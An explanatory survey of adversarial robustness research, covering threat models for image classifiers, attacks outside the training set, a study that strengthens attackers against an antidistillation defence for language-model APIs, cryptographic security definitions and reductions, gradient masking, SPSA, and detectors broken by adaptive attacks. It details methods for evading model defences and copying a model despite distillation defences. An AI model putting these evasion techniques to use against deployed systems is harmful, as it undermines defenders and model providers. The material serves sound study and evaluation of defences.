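| ℓ∞ only | 91.1% | 12.1% | 11.3% | 6.8% |
| ℓ1 only | 0.0% | 78.5% | 50.6% | 0.0% |
| ℓ2 only | 0.4% | 68.0% | 71.8% | 0.4% |
| Every attack on each image | 76.7% | 53.9% | 58.3% | 49.9% |
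| Strongest attack on each image | 71.7% | 62.6% | 56.0% | 52.4% |

The network trained only on ℓ∞ attacks did very well against them but hardly better than an undefended network against the other types. Training on all three types protected much better against the combined class, but only to about 50%. If one network could match the best specialist on each type, and the vulnerable images overlapped as much as possible, the last column could reach 71.8%. Part of the shortfall comes from the training method, which led the networks to resist gradient-based ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks by making their gradients useless. Attacks that need no gradients still succeeded.

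The drop in robustness was smaller on CIFAR-10, where the best network withstood both ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks on 61.1% of test images, compared with a possible 66.2%.

Tramèr and Boneh also proved that the conflict is unavoidable in some tasks. In their example, the label is +1 or −1, and each input has one strong feature and many weak ones. The strong feature is also +1 or −1 and usually equals the label. Each weak feature is a random number with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean that is close to zero but has the same sign as the label. Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each with a mean of 0.02 times the label. For an input labelled +1, their sum has a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of 100, so the sign of the sum gives the right label 97.7% of the time.

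An ℓ∞ attacker with a limit of 0.04 can lower every weak feature by 0.04, which moves the mean of their sum to −200 and leaves its sign correct only 2.3% of the time. It cannot flip the strong feature. An ℓ1 attacker with a limit of 2 can flip the strong feature, but it can move the sum by at most 2, which rarely changes the sign. A classifier can therefore resist the ℓ∞ attacker by relying on the strong feature, or the ℓ1 attacker by relying on the weak ones.

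No classifier can be robust to both the ℓ∞ attack and the ℓ1 attack in Tramèr and Boneh's example. An input whose strong feature suggests +1 and whose weak features suggest −1 could be a +1 input after the ℓ∞ attack or a −1 input after the ℓ1 attack. The two attacks produce such inputs with exactly the same distribution, so no classifier can distinguish the two cases. The error rates under the two attacks must therefore average at least 50%, which a classifier would get by always giving the same answer. Tramèr and Boneh note that their example is much simpler than real data, so the proof does not show that image classifiers face an equally severe conflict.

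A threat model that lists several permitted changes has to specify whether the attacker may combine them, because a network that resists two types of change separately may fail when an attacker mixes them. Tramèr and Boneh combined a smaller rotation and shift of the image with a smaller ℓ∞ change, so that the two changes together used one full budget. Their best MNIST network for these two types was 83.8% accurate when the attacker could use either one, and 62.6% accurate when the attacker could mix them. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 65.7% to 56.0%.

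### Attacks the defender did not foresee

Enlarging S helps only with changes that someone has thought of. Kang and colleagues tried to measure how networks handle unforeseen changes by keeping some attacks out of training. They trained 48 networks on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and tested them against attacks that included simulated fog and snow. Each network's score against an attack compares its accuracy with the best accuracy achieved by training against that attack, and a score of 100 means the two are equal.

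Training against stronger ℓ∞ attacks eventually made the networks worse at resisting other attacks. As the training limit increased from 4 to 32 brightness levels, the score on ℓ∞ attacks rose from 72.1 to 88.1, but the average score on six other attacks fell from 42.3 to 31.8. A developer who looked only at the ℓ∞ score would have missed this decline.

The current version of the paper by Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019) has 19 attacks that do not limit pixel changes directly. In the snow attack, for instance, the attacker adjusts the brightness of individual snowflakes, and ε limits those adjustments. Each attack has an exact perturbation set, but the resulting pictures may look quite different from the originals. The main score is the average accuracy under eight of the attacks, which the defender may not train on. The attacker has full access to the model.

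A standard ResNet-50, a common image network, scored 1.6% on this test. Training it on ℓ∞ attacks raised the score to 10.0%, and training it on ℓ2 attacks raised it to 13.9%. A larger modern network, ConvNeXt-V2-large, scored 19.2% without adversarial training, although its accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack at 4/255 was 0.0%. The networks differ in size and training data, so this is not a fair comparison of training methods. Across all the models that Kaufmann and colleagues tested, robustness to norm-limited attacks correlated with robustness to the new attacks, but one is not a substitute for the other.

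The score also covers only the listed attacks, even though the defender did not see the list, and because it is an average, it is higher than the worst-case accuracy. One adversarially trained ConvNeXt averaged 22.3% accuracy, with 47.9% under an attack that overlays a wood-grain pattern and 2.5% under one that overlays coloured polygons. An attacker free to choose among the eight attacks could reduce the model's accuracy to 2.5% or less. Kang and colleagues say that their test gives no exhaustive guarantee over all conceivable attacks.

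Work from 2025 and 2026 still tests on unseen attacks, but often on a narrower range. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* trains models with ℓ∞ attacks and tests them on common image corruptions and 12 attacks across three distance measures. It acknowledges that a gap to real-world conditions remains. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) uses ℓ∞ attacks to tune a defence that cleans images before classification, and reports 65.11% accuracy under ℓ1 attacks and 73.57% under ℓ2 attacks on CIFAR-10. These attacks count as unseen because the defence was not tuned on them, but ℓ1 and ℓ2 limits have been in use for years. Hou and Liu judge that all the main approaches, including larger models and training on several threats, still bring limited gains across different kinds of threat.

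### Do real attackers make small changes?

Gilmer and colleagues object to the usual threat model itself. In their view, papers on defences had mostly studied "toy games" unrelated to any specific security concern. Few attackers need a change that nobody can see. They distinguish five sets of rules that an attacker might have to follow:

- The altered input must be indistinguishable from the original.
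- The attacker may change it visibly but must preserve its content.
- The attacker may submit any input that would not look suspicious.
- The input must contain a certain payload, such as malware that still runs.
- The attacker may submit anything.

Small limits on pixel changes are an attempt to express the first rule. The second fits one of their main examples, in which someone illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match and has to get past software that recognises copyrighted video. The viewers want the attack to succeed, so they will put up with a cropped picture or a recording of a television screen, and pirates already use such methods. Even a true guarantee that no pixel change below 8/255 will fool the software would be of little use to the broadcaster.

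Small changes do occur in some real attacks. Kaufmann and colleagues mention online advertisers who alter pixels in their adverts to get past ad blockers. Gilmer and colleagues also exempt some earlier work on spam and malware, which justified its restrictions by pointing to real attackers. They demand that anyone who studies a set of rules for security reasons give at least one convincing example of an attacker bound by those rules.

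One reply is that a narrow and exact class is a necessary first test. Mądry and colleagues called robustness to well-defined classes a "stepping stone" towards fully resistant models, and named better measures of visual similarity as a direction for future work. This reasoning holds when the narrow class lies inside the realistic one. A video pirate who may crop the picture may also leave it uncropped and change the pixels slightly, so software that fails against small changes fails against this pirate too. An exact class also allows a definite answer about robustness, which "any change that preserves the content" does not, because nobody has a formula for the content of an image or a text.

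An attacker who can only hold a printed picture in front of a camera cannot control individual pixels, so a system's failure against tiny pixel changes does not prove that this attacker will succeed. Passing the small-change test is also no evidence of robustness to the larger class of attacks, and Kang and colleagues found that training harder for the test can reduce robustness to other attacks. The test is therefore most useful for ruling systems out, and it is harder to justify designing a system mainly to pass it.

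### When a defence counts as broken

Disputes over whether an attack has "broken" a defence often depend on the threat model. A recent example concerns distillation, which means training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model, sometimes to copy its abilities without permission. In *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) studied antidistillation sampling, a defence that alters the teacher's choice of words to make its answers less useful for training, while trying to keep them useful to ordinary customers.

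The threat model describes the attacker by the number of queries, the number of different questions available, and the features of the interface. The original evaluation used 5,231 school mathematics questions and allowed one query per question. Under those rules, the defence lowered the student's accuracy by about 40% but also lowered the teacher's by 20%. Libon and colleagues kept the same questions and models and strengthened the attacker in stages.

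First, they deleted repetitive passages from the teacher's answers before training the student. The original attacker could already have done this, since it needs no extra queries, yet it raised the student's accuracy well above the published result. They then allowed more queries. At the three weakest defence settings they examined, making twice as many queries as there were questions almost restored the accuracy that a student reaches without the defence. Finally, they let the attacker supply the first word of each answer, which some providers allow. This added about 5 percentage points to the student's accuracy, and with enough queries the student recovered almost fully at every setting that kept the teacher reasonably accurate.

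Only the first result contradicts the original evaluation, because the evaluation's rules allowed attackers to delete text. The other two concern larger classes of attackers, which the evaluation did not cover. All three results are consistent with the defence limiting an attacker who has one query per question, though by less than its developers reported. A claim that the defence is "broken" or that it "works" is incomplete unless it specifies which of these attackers it refers to.

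The wider classes are plausible. Because the defence makes the teacher less accurate, an honest customer will sometimes ask the same question again. Libon and colleagues argue that the threat model should allow an attacker at least as many queries as such a customer would need. The interface also varies between providers and over time. DeepSeek lets customers supply the start of an answer. Anthropic did too, but removed the feature starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The same defence would therefore face a different class of attackers depending on the company and the model version.

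## Limits on what the attacker can compute: cryptography and first-order adversaries

A threat model can limit the attacker's computation as well as the change that the attacker may make to an input. Cryptographers have defined security this way since the 1980s. Mądry and colleagues followed that example when they proposed security against a first-order adversary, an attacker who uses only a network's outputs and gradients.

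### A game with two messages

In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message with a published key, but only the holder of the matching private key can decrypt it. Cryptographers define its security through a game, which Koblitz and Menezes (2004) describe in *Another Look at "Provable Security"*:

1. The attacker chooses two messages of the same length.
2. The defender tosses a coin to pick one of them, encrypts it, and gives the attacker the result, called the ciphertext.
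3. The attacker guesses which message the ciphertext contains.

A more demanding version also lets the attacker ask for decryptions of any other ciphertexts, both before and after choosing the messages.

A blind guess is right half the time, so the attacker's advantage is the success rate minus one half. An attacker who is right 60% of the time has an advantage of 0.1. The scheme is secure if every attacker within a stated limit on computing time has a negligible advantage. In theoretical work the limit is usually polynomial time, meaning the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the key length. In practice, cryptographers also use concrete limits, such as 2¹²⁸ steps. Some limit is necessary because an attacker with unlimited time could try every private key.

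An attacker can always win this game against a scheme that turns the same message into the same ciphertext every time. The attacker encrypts both messages with the published key and checks which result matches the ciphertext it was given, for an advantage of 0.5. Secure schemes therefore mix fresh random numbers into each encryption.

The definition has the same form as the class claim for classifiers, with "every program that runs within the limit" in place of "every δ in S". It does not restrict how the program works.

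### Turning an attack into a solver

Nobody can test every program, so cryptographers rely on reductions, which are proofs that any successful attack would also solve a mathematical problem that people believe is hard. Koblitz and Menezes explain the idea with an encryption scheme that Michael Rabin published in 1979. Its public key is a number n, the product of two secret primes, and a message m is encrypted as the remainder of m² after division by n. The hard problem is finding the two primes.

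Suppose someone has a program that recovers messages from ciphertexts. The following steps use it to factor n = 77:

1. Pick a random number, such as 10, and encrypt it. The ciphertext is 23, because 100 leaves a remainder of 23.
2. Run the program on 23. Four numbers below 77 encrypt to 23, namely 10, 32, 45 and 67, and the program has no way of telling which one was picked.
3. If the program returns 45, subtract 10 to get 35. The greatest common divisor of 35 and 77 is 7, one of the primes. An answer of 32 yields the other prime, 11, in the same way.
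4. If the program returns 10 or 67, start again with a new number.

Each try works with probability one half, so the chance that ten tries all fail is less than one in a thousand. Anyone who can read Rabin messages can therefore factor n. The argument uses only the program's answers, so it also applies to programs that nobody has written yet.

Recovering messages is as hard as factoring for attackers who only see ciphertexts, but this guarantee does not cover attackers with more access. Ronald Rivest noticed that an attacker who can trick the key's owner into decrypting chosen ciphertexts can follow the same four steps, with the owner in place of the program. The attacker soon learns the primes and can then read every later message.

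### Loose proofs and attacks outside the model

Koblitz and Menezes doubt that such proofs give as much assurance as the phrase "provable security" suggests. One of their concerns is how much of the assumed security a reduction loses. In *Another Look at Provable Security*, Menezes (2012) considers the RSA-FDH signature scheme and assumes that solving the underlying problem takes an attacker at least 2⁸⁰ steps. The classic reduction loses a factor of up to 2⁶⁰, so it only guarantees that a forgery takes more than 2²⁰ steps, or about a million, which is trivial for a computer. Restoring the guarantee to 2⁸⁰ would require a key of at least 4,000 bits instead of 1,024. Menezes remarks that nobody would take that recommendation seriously.

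The loss can correspond to a real attack. A message authentication code is a short tag showing that a message came from someone with a secret key. With 80-bit keys, forging a tag for one chosen user takes about 2⁸⁰ tries. If there are 2²⁰ users, an attacker can collect everyone's tag for the same message and try keys until one reproduces any of those tags, which takes about 2⁶⁰ tries. The security proof for many users is correct because it allows for exactly this loss, but it doesn't guarantee that an attack takes 2⁸⁰ tries.

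Attackers may also do things that the definition leaves out, such as timing a decryption, measuring the power it uses or provoking error messages. Koblitz and Menezes (2011) conclude in *Another Look at Security Definitions* that even elegant definitions do not fully model what attackers do.

Damgård, in *A “proof-reading” of some issues in cryptography*, accepts most of these facts but defends the method. His main example is Daniel Bleichenbacher's attack on a widely used protocol built on RSA encryption. Bleichenbacher sent altered ciphertexts to the recipient and learned about the secret message by observing which ones the recipient rejected as badly formatted. The attack bypassed the RSA problem without solving it, and even a very loose reduction covering such attackers would have ruled it out. Koblitz and Menezes agree that a protocol with a proof of security against chosen-ciphertext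 attacks would have stopped it. The remaining disagreement is mostly quantitative. Damgård grants that a loose reduction does not help in choosing key sizes, and the attack on many users shows that this can matter.

### The hard problem may be easier than it looks

Damgård also acknowledges that nobody knows how to prove any concrete problem hard in the sense these reductions require. Confidence that a problem is hard comes from years of failed attempts to solve it.

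The signature scheme HAWK shows how quickly that confidence can drop. It is a candidate in a NIST competition for signatures that would withstand quantum computers, and it had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Its security depends on how hard it is to recover a hidden transformation between two lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview, one of the company's AI models, found a better attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. For the smallest version, HAWK-256, the attack reduced the expected work of recovering the private key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million.

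The attack uses a symmetry in HAWK's lattice. Mathematicians had already proved that finding such a symmetry efficiently would allow an attack, but they had not settled whether anyone could do so. Cryptography Engineering (2026) points out that outsiders can easily check the result by running the code and seeing whether it recovers keys.

HAWK was not in use. The Hacker News (2026) notes that HAWK-256 is only a practice target for attackers, while HAWK-512 and HAWK-1024 are the sizes meant for use. Attacking those remains impractical. The new attack still takes exponential time, so HAWK is as secure as before under the polynomial-time definition. But its users would need keys twice as long for the same protection, which would remove much of the scheme's appeal.

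A failed attack is stronger evidence of security when the attacker tried harder. Anthropic also used the model on AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data with a shared key. In the first runs, the model concluded that there was nothing easy to find in such a heavily studied cipher. After a researcher repeatedly prompted it to look for new ideas, it found an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best on a weakened version with 7 of the usual 10 rounds. The attack does not affect the full cipher.

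In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement that each company's researchers had independently found flaws in cryptographic methods used on the internet. The flaws are mathematical, so they had been there all along. They do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and the companies consider them no immediate threat to the public. As the statement puts it, cryptographic systems "earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them".

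The replacement standards also depend partly on that kind of trust. The cr.yp.to blog's *Understanding lattice risks* (2026) disputes an argument for using ML-KEM, one of the new standards, without an older scheme as a backup. The argument was that no known attack exploits ML-KEM's special structure at the relevant key sizes, and that an asymptotic reduction, which concerns behaviour as keys grow, supports the hardness of the underlying problem. In December, Anthropic released theoretical papers on structured lattices, on which ML-KEM relies. One gives a quantum algorithm that beats earlier methods only at key sizes far larger than anyone uses. According to a company statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Tech Giants Back Government Push For Quantum-Safe Security* (2026), the results lowered Anthropic's long-term confidence in these lattices, although it still considers ML-KEM one of the strongest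 algorithms available.

So even a cryptographic guarantee depends partly on failed attacks. Its advantage is that the attacks all target one clearly stated problem, which many systems share. Every failed attempt to factor large numbers is evidence that every system whose security reduces to factoring is secure.

### A bounded attacker for neural networks

Mądry and colleagues compared their first-order adversary with cryptography's polynomial-time attacker. They restricted the attacker's method instead of its running time because researchers did not yet understand how much computation many machine-learning problems require. But people solved the vast majority of these problems with gradients, so an attacker limited to gradients seemed to represent what was feasible.

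This kind of limit only helps if some attack is known to be close to the best in the class. PGD was the obvious candidate, but it moves towards higher loss only until it reaches a local maximum, where every small move lowers the loss. The loss may be much higher elsewhere in the perturbation set.

To see how common such peaks are, Mądry and colleagues took five test images from MNIST and five from CIFAR-10. For each image, they started PGD from 100,000 random points in the perturbation set and ran it until the loss levelled off. They did this on both ordinary and adversarially trained networks.

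The PGD runs ended at many different peaks of the loss. Two peaks were typically about as far apart as two random points, and the loss dipped along the line between them. But for each image and network, the final losses were tightly clustered, with no extreme outliers, and they were much lower for the adversarially trained network. Some of the changes that PGD found even pointed against the gradient at the original image, so an attacker who relied on that gradient alone would have missed them.

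Mądry and colleagues conjectured from this that an attacker who uses only gradients will not find significantly better peaks than PGD does. If so, a network that resists PGD resists every first-order attack. They wrote that such robustness would cover "all current approaches" and would be stronger still against attackers who cannot see gradients.

### What 100,000 restarts can establish

The experiment gives strong evidence about what PGD does from random starting points. If 100,000 independent runs on an image find no outlier, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 in 33,000 starting points for that image lead to an outlier.

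The evidence about other images is much weaker. Even if the five images from each data set were a random sample, they would provide little evidence about rare cases. If 45% of all images had a much higher peak that this search could find, a random sample of five would still include none of them about 5% of the time.

The experiment also doesn't rule out high peaks that PGD almost never reaches, as Mądry and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a developer adds a hidden rule that makes a network return the wrong label whenever the last digits of certain pixel values spell out a password. Changing those digits takes only a tiny ε, so every image has an adversarial example. Gradients don't reveal the password, and a random start has practically no chance of hitting it. All 100,000 runs would end in the usual cluster, but an attacker who knew the password would succeed every time.

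The example shows that restricting attackers to gradients can exclude some who need hardly any computation, though nobody suggests that adversarial training produces such rules. A class defined by a cryptographic time limit would include the attacker with the password, because that attack takes almost no time.

### Accuracy as the attacks get stronger

Mądry and colleagues also attacked their adversarially trained networks with increasing amounts of computation. The third column of the table gives the number of gradients the attack computes for each image.

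| Data set and limit | Attack | Gradients | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | FGSM | 1 | 95.6% |
| | PGD, 40 steps | 40 | 93.2% |
| | PGD, 100 steps | 100 | 91.8% |
| | PGD, 40 steps, 20 starts | 800 | 90.4% |
| | PGD, 100 steps, 20 starts | 2,000 | 89.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | FGSM | 1 | 56.1% |
| | PGD, 7 steps | 7 | 50.0% |
| | PGD, 20 steps | 20 | 45.8% |

These declines are small compared with that of the FGSM-trained network, which lost all its accuracy under PGD. That supports the view that the PGD-trained networks are truly more robust. But the MNIST accuracy was still falling in the last row.

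With 40 steps, using 20 starting points instead of one lowered accuracy by 2.8 percentage points, even though every run ends at nearly the same loss. This is probably because accuracy depends on a threshold. If the network only just classifies an image correctly, a slightly higher peak in the loss is enough to change the predicted label. The conjecture is that no gradient attack finds "significantly" higher peaks, so it could be true even if a better attack lowered accuracy by several points.

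The choice of loss also affects how much a first-order attack lowers accuracy, even when the number of gradients computed is the same. On MNIST, with 40 steps and one start, accuracy was 93.2% under the standard attack, 92.7% when the attack aimed for a particular wrong label, and 94.0% when it maximised the gap between the scores of the wrong and right labels.

The CIFAR-10 network was tested less heavily than the MNIST network, since the strongest attack on it used 20 gradients per image rather than 2,000. Mądry and colleagues report that other attack settings did not lower the CIFAR-10 accuracy much more.

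### When the gradient is useless

The MNIST network also shows that PGD is not always reliable. The network was trained against ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3, but Mądry and colleagues also tested it on changes limited by ℓ2 distance. PGD found hardly any adversarial examples, even at an ℓ2 limit of 4.5. At that limit, an attacker can turn 20 pixels from fully black to fully white. Some of the altered digits no longer looked like the original to a person, so no sensible classifier could be that robust.

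Mądry and colleagues then tried a decision-based attack, which uses only the labels the network returns. Under this attack, the network proved much more vulnerable to ℓ2 changes than PGD had suggested, though still less vulnerable than an ordinary network. The probable explanation is gradient masking, where a network's gradients don't lead an attacker to misclassified inputs even though such inputs are nearby.

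A toy classifier shows how the thresholds in the network's first layer, which filter out small pixel values, can hide a weakness. Take an all-black image of 784 pixels, the size of an MNIST digit, and let a be the brightness of one particular pixel. The classifier's score is

1 − 2 · max(0, a − 0.3),

and a positive score is the correct answer. While a is below 0.3, the score stays at exactly 1 and its slope is zero.

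The classifier is perfectly robust against an ℓ∞ attacker with a limit of 0.3, because a cannot rise above 0.3. An ℓ2 attacker with a limit of 2 can raise a to 1, which lowers the score to −0.4. PGD will almost certainly miss this attack. A random starting point spreads the ℓ2 budget over all 784 pixels and changes a typical pixel by only about 0.07, so a stays in the flat region, where gradient steps do not move it.

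The same threshold is therefore a real defence against one class of attackers and a source of gradient masking against another. Whether a network masks its gradients depends on the perturbation set as well as the network.

The decision-based attack uses only the network's outputs, so it falls within the first-order class. On this network and with this distance measure, resisting PGD did not mean resisting all first-order attacks. The result also contradicts the expectation that attackers without gradients would be easier to resist. Mądry and colleagues made their conjecture about ℓ∞ attacks, for which they had run the restart experiment, so the ℓ2 result does not refute it.

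### Attacks without gradients

Uesato and colleagues tested several defences for gradient masking with SPSA, an old optimisation method that needs only the model's output scores. SPSA moves each pixel up or down at random by a small fixed amount, then makes the opposite move from the original image and compares the two scores. Averaging many such comparisons gives an estimate of the gradient.

For example, suppose a defence rounds each brightness to the nearest 0.01 before the earlier toy score, 2a − 3b + c − 1.1, is computed. A tiny change then has no effect, so the exact gradient is zero almost everywhere. SPSA with moves of 0.03 still works because each move crosses several rounding steps. The middle column of the table shows the difference between the two scores divided by 0.06, the distance between the two values of each pixel. Multiplying that number by the directions gives the gradient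 estimate.

| Directions for the three pixels | Change in score per unit | Estimated gradient |
|---|---|---|
| (+1, +1, +1) | 0 | (0, 0, 0) |
| (+1, +1, −1) | −2 | (−2, −2, +2) |
| (+1, −1, +1) | 6 | (+6, −6, +6) |
| (+1, −1, −1) | 4 | (+4, −4, −4) |
| Average | | (+2, −3, +1) |

The four opposite directions give the same estimates. The average equals the weights of the original classifier, so this attack recovers them despite the rounding.

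One defence that Uesato and colleagues tested, PixelDefend, uses a second network, trained to judge how typical an image is, to shift each input towards a more typical image before classification. The shift takes many steps, and gradients shrink to almost nothing when propagated back through them. On CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255, PixelDefend was 75% accurate under the strongest attack from its original evaluation, which made adversarial examples on the undefended network and transferred them to the defended one. SPSA, applied to the whole system, lowered accuracy to about 10%. Uesato and colleagues could run this experiment on only 100 test images, but a difference of 65 percentage points is far too large to be sampling error.

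JPEG compression, another defence, has the same weakness as rounding. On ImageNet with a limit of 2/255, it kept 15% accuracy against transferred examples and 0% against SPSA.

The adversarially trained network, a CIFAR-10 network trained by the method of Mądry and colleagues, held up much better. It was 47% accurate under PGD and 51% under SPSA, so the gradient-free attack was weaker. SPSA succeeded where PGD had failed on only 0.2% of the images, or two in a sample of 1,000. If gradient masking had been protecting this network, SPSA would probably have found many more such images. Uesato and colleagues note that earlier work on small networks had also found PGD to be close to optimal, but they call their own evidence "far from conclusive".

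SPSA can also mislead an evaluator who runs it with too little computation. Uesato and colleagues varied the number of gradient estimates per step in attacks on an undefended ImageNet network that was 75% accurate on ordinary images. They compared SPSA with ZOO, another gradient-free attack.

| Estimates per step | Accuracy under SPSA | Accuracy under ZOO |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 29% | 72% |
| 512 | 21% | 69% |
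| 2,048 | 2% | 43% |
| 8,192 | 0% | 10% |

An evaluator who ran only the smallest ZOO attack would have judged the undefended network almost perfectly robust. Giving SPSA 32 times as much computation reduced accuracy under attack from 29% to zero.

In cryptography, a factor of 32 is tiny. Adding five bits to a well-designed secret key multiplies the computation needed to try every key by 32 and adds almost no work for the user. PixelDefend also makes attacks require more computation, because an attacker has to run its slow cleaning step for every query, but the defender has to run the same step for every image. Doubling the computation in that step would roughly double the work for both sides. Uesato and colleagues treat this added computation as another form of obscurity, since a longer attack might find still more adversarial examples.

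### What a reduction would add

The evidence that PGD-trained networks are robust is stronger than a list of failed attacks. The clustered losses suggest why attacks stop improving, and attacks with SPSA provided a different test of that explanation. But the robustness claim still lacks two things that cryptographic claims have.

Only the cryptographic limit defines a precise class of attackers. "First-order" does not specify how many steps the attacker may take, how many starting points to try or which loss to maximise, and each of these changed the measured accuracy. A real attacker who has a network's parameters can also study them directly, as the owner of the hidden password could, and has no reason to use only gradients. A limit of 2¹²⁸ steps applies to any method, and cryptographers generally consider that much computation out of reach for any real attacker.

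The other is a reduction, which for a classifier would be a proof that any program able to find adversarial examples within S could also solve some well-studied hard problem. Mądry and colleagues have no such proof, so their evidence applies only to the networks they tested. Someone who trains a new network, or changes the distance measure on the old one, has to collect new evidence.

Reductions are possible if the system does more than classify. Suppose a camera digitally signs each photograph, and the system rejects any photograph without a valid signature. Under the standard definition of a secure signature scheme, an attacker who has seen signatures on many messages of their choice still cannot produce a valid signature for a new message. Anyone who alters a photograph and gets it accepted has produced such a signature, and so has broken the scheme. The guarantee therefore covers alterations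 of any size by any attacker who cannot break the scheme.

However, the classifier is as fragile as before, and the signature protects a photograph only after the camera has taken it. If an attacker puts a misleading sticker on a road sign, the camera will produce a validly signed photograph of the altered sign. The system also has to reject every unaltered photograph from a camera that does not sign its images.

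## Why testing with attacks can miss a stronger one

Most evidence that image classifiers are robust consists of attacks that failed, sometimes only because they searched badly for inputs the classifier would get wrong. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts more than thirty peer-reviewed image defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective.

### The record from 2017 to 2020

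In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined ten methods of detecting altered images, taken from the first seven papers on the subject. They considered attackers who knew nothing about the detector, those who knew its design but not its parameters, and those who knew everything about it.

Six of the ten detection methods did much worse against Carlini and Wagner's stronger attack than their developers had reported, even when the attacker did not know about the detector. One detector had caught 99% of the adversarial examples made with FGSM or another simple attack. It caught 81% of those made with the stronger attack, and only by also rejecting 28% of ordinary images. An attacker with full knowledge of the detector could get past all ten methods. Five methods added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple data sets.

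Several detectors relied on a quirk of the attacks or the data. One used a statistical difference between ordinary and attacked MNIST digits. Carlini and Wagner traced this difference to the margins of the images, which are almost always black in the original digits but slightly lighter after the usual attacks. When they made adversarial digits without this difference, the detector missed them. The difference also disappeared on CIFAR-10 photographs, which have no black margins.

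Another detector ran the network 30 times, switching off random parts each time, and rejected an image if the answers varied too much. Carlini and Wagner designed an adaptive attack, meaning one that uses knowledge of the defence, but the detector still caught 60% of the adversarial examples. They found that their loss function was hard for gradient descent to minimise, so they replaced it with an average over several randomly thinned networks, and the new attack succeeded 98% of the time. If they had stopped after the first attempt, they could have reported that the detector resisted an adaptive attack. The new attack did need changes about five times as large on CIFAR-10, though these were still too small to see, and Carlini and Wagner considered this detector the only one of the ten methods that they had not completely broken.

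In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined the nine defences presented at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, whose papers argued for white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly, within the threat model that each paper had chosen. The table gives an example of each cause of masking they found.

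| Cause of the masking | Defence | Reported accuracy | How the new attack got a gradient | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps with no slope | Thermometer encoding, which turns each brightness into a row of ones and zeros | 50% | Replaced the steps with a smooth ramp | 0% |
| Fresh randomness | Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | Averaged over many random draws | 0.0% |
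| A very long computation | PixelDefend, which cleans the image first | 46% | Treated the cleaning as if it left the image unchanged | 9% |

In the first and third rows, the attack still ran the complete defence to see how it classified the image, and used the approximation only to choose the direction of the next step. The developers of the resizing defence had considered an attack that covered more of the random choices but dismissed it as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues did not need to cover every choice, because a change that fools the network on a moderate sample of them usually fools it on the rest.

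The two defences that did not rely on masking were forms of adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not reduce either defence's accuracy below the reported figure.

Developers responded by testing more carefully. In 2017 almost none tried adaptive attacks on their own defences, but by 2020 nearly all did. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, then examined thirteen defences from three leading conferences and, using existing techniques, substantially reduced the accuracy of all of them. The developers had often reused an adaptive attack that beat an earlier defence without changing it to suit the new defence.

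One of the thirteen, called k-winners-take-all, sets all but the largest outputs of each layer to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which outputs are largest, so the network's scores change abruptly and the gradient at any one point doesn't reliably show an attacker how to change the image. Its developers reported 50.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a version that also used adversarial training. When Tramèr and colleagues attacked it using the gradient averaged over 20,000 random points around the image, accuracy fell to 0.16%. Adversarial training alone would have produced a far more robust network. The defence had prevented the attack used in training from finding adversarial examples, so the network never learned to resist them.

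These counts do not show what share of all published defences fail. Tramèr and colleagues chose their thirteen to illustrate different ideas and left out defences they expected to fail in the same way as one already chosen. The ICLR study is closer to a fair sample because it covered every defence at one conference that met its criteria, but that was only nine defences. Many other defences have never been independently tested. In 2019 there was about one paper re-examining earlier defences for every ten proposing new ones, according to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019).

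### How one detector passed its tests

Another of the thirteen was a detector that Roth and colleagues proposed in 2019. They expected adversarial examples to be more sensitive to noise than ordinary images, so the detector adds random noise to the image many times and measures how much the winning class's lead in score over the other classes drops on average. If the lead drops too much, the detector rejects the image.

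The invented scores below show how the detector treats different images if it rejects any drop of more than 3.

| Image | Lead without noise | Average lead with noise | Drop | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image | 8 | 7 | 1 | Accepted |
| Made by PGD | 30 | 18 | 12 | Rejected |
| Made by an attack that seeks the smallest change | 0.1 | −4 | 4.1 | Rejected |
| Made by matching the scores of an ordinary image | 8 | 6.5 | 1.5 | Accepted |

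The developers' tests failed to expose the weakness for the following reasons:

1. They ran PGD, which goes on raising the loss after the label has changed. It therefore produces images that the network misclassifies with extreme confidence, and such a large lead has a long way to fall.
2. They ran an attack that looks for the smallest successful change. It stops just past the boundary between two classes, where a little noise is enough to restore the original label.
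3. They ran an adaptive attack that combined PGD with averaging over the noise. Its images withstood noise better, but the network was still far too confident about them, so the detector continued to catch most of them.

Roth and colleagues reported that their detector caught 71.4% of attacks on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation limit of 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues reasoned that an adversarial example would evade the detector if it had the same confidence and resistance to noise as an ordinary image. They picked an ordinary image of another class and used PGD to change the attacked image until its scores nearly matched that image's scores. The new attack fooled the classifier every time, and the detector caught only 17% of its images.

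A version of the detector that used ten kinds of noise, and needed more computation, caught just 10% of the adversarial examples. Because each test could raise a false alarm, using more tests meant making each one more lenient. Tramèr and colleagues then averaged over the noise while matching the scores, and the detector caught none of the adversarial examples.

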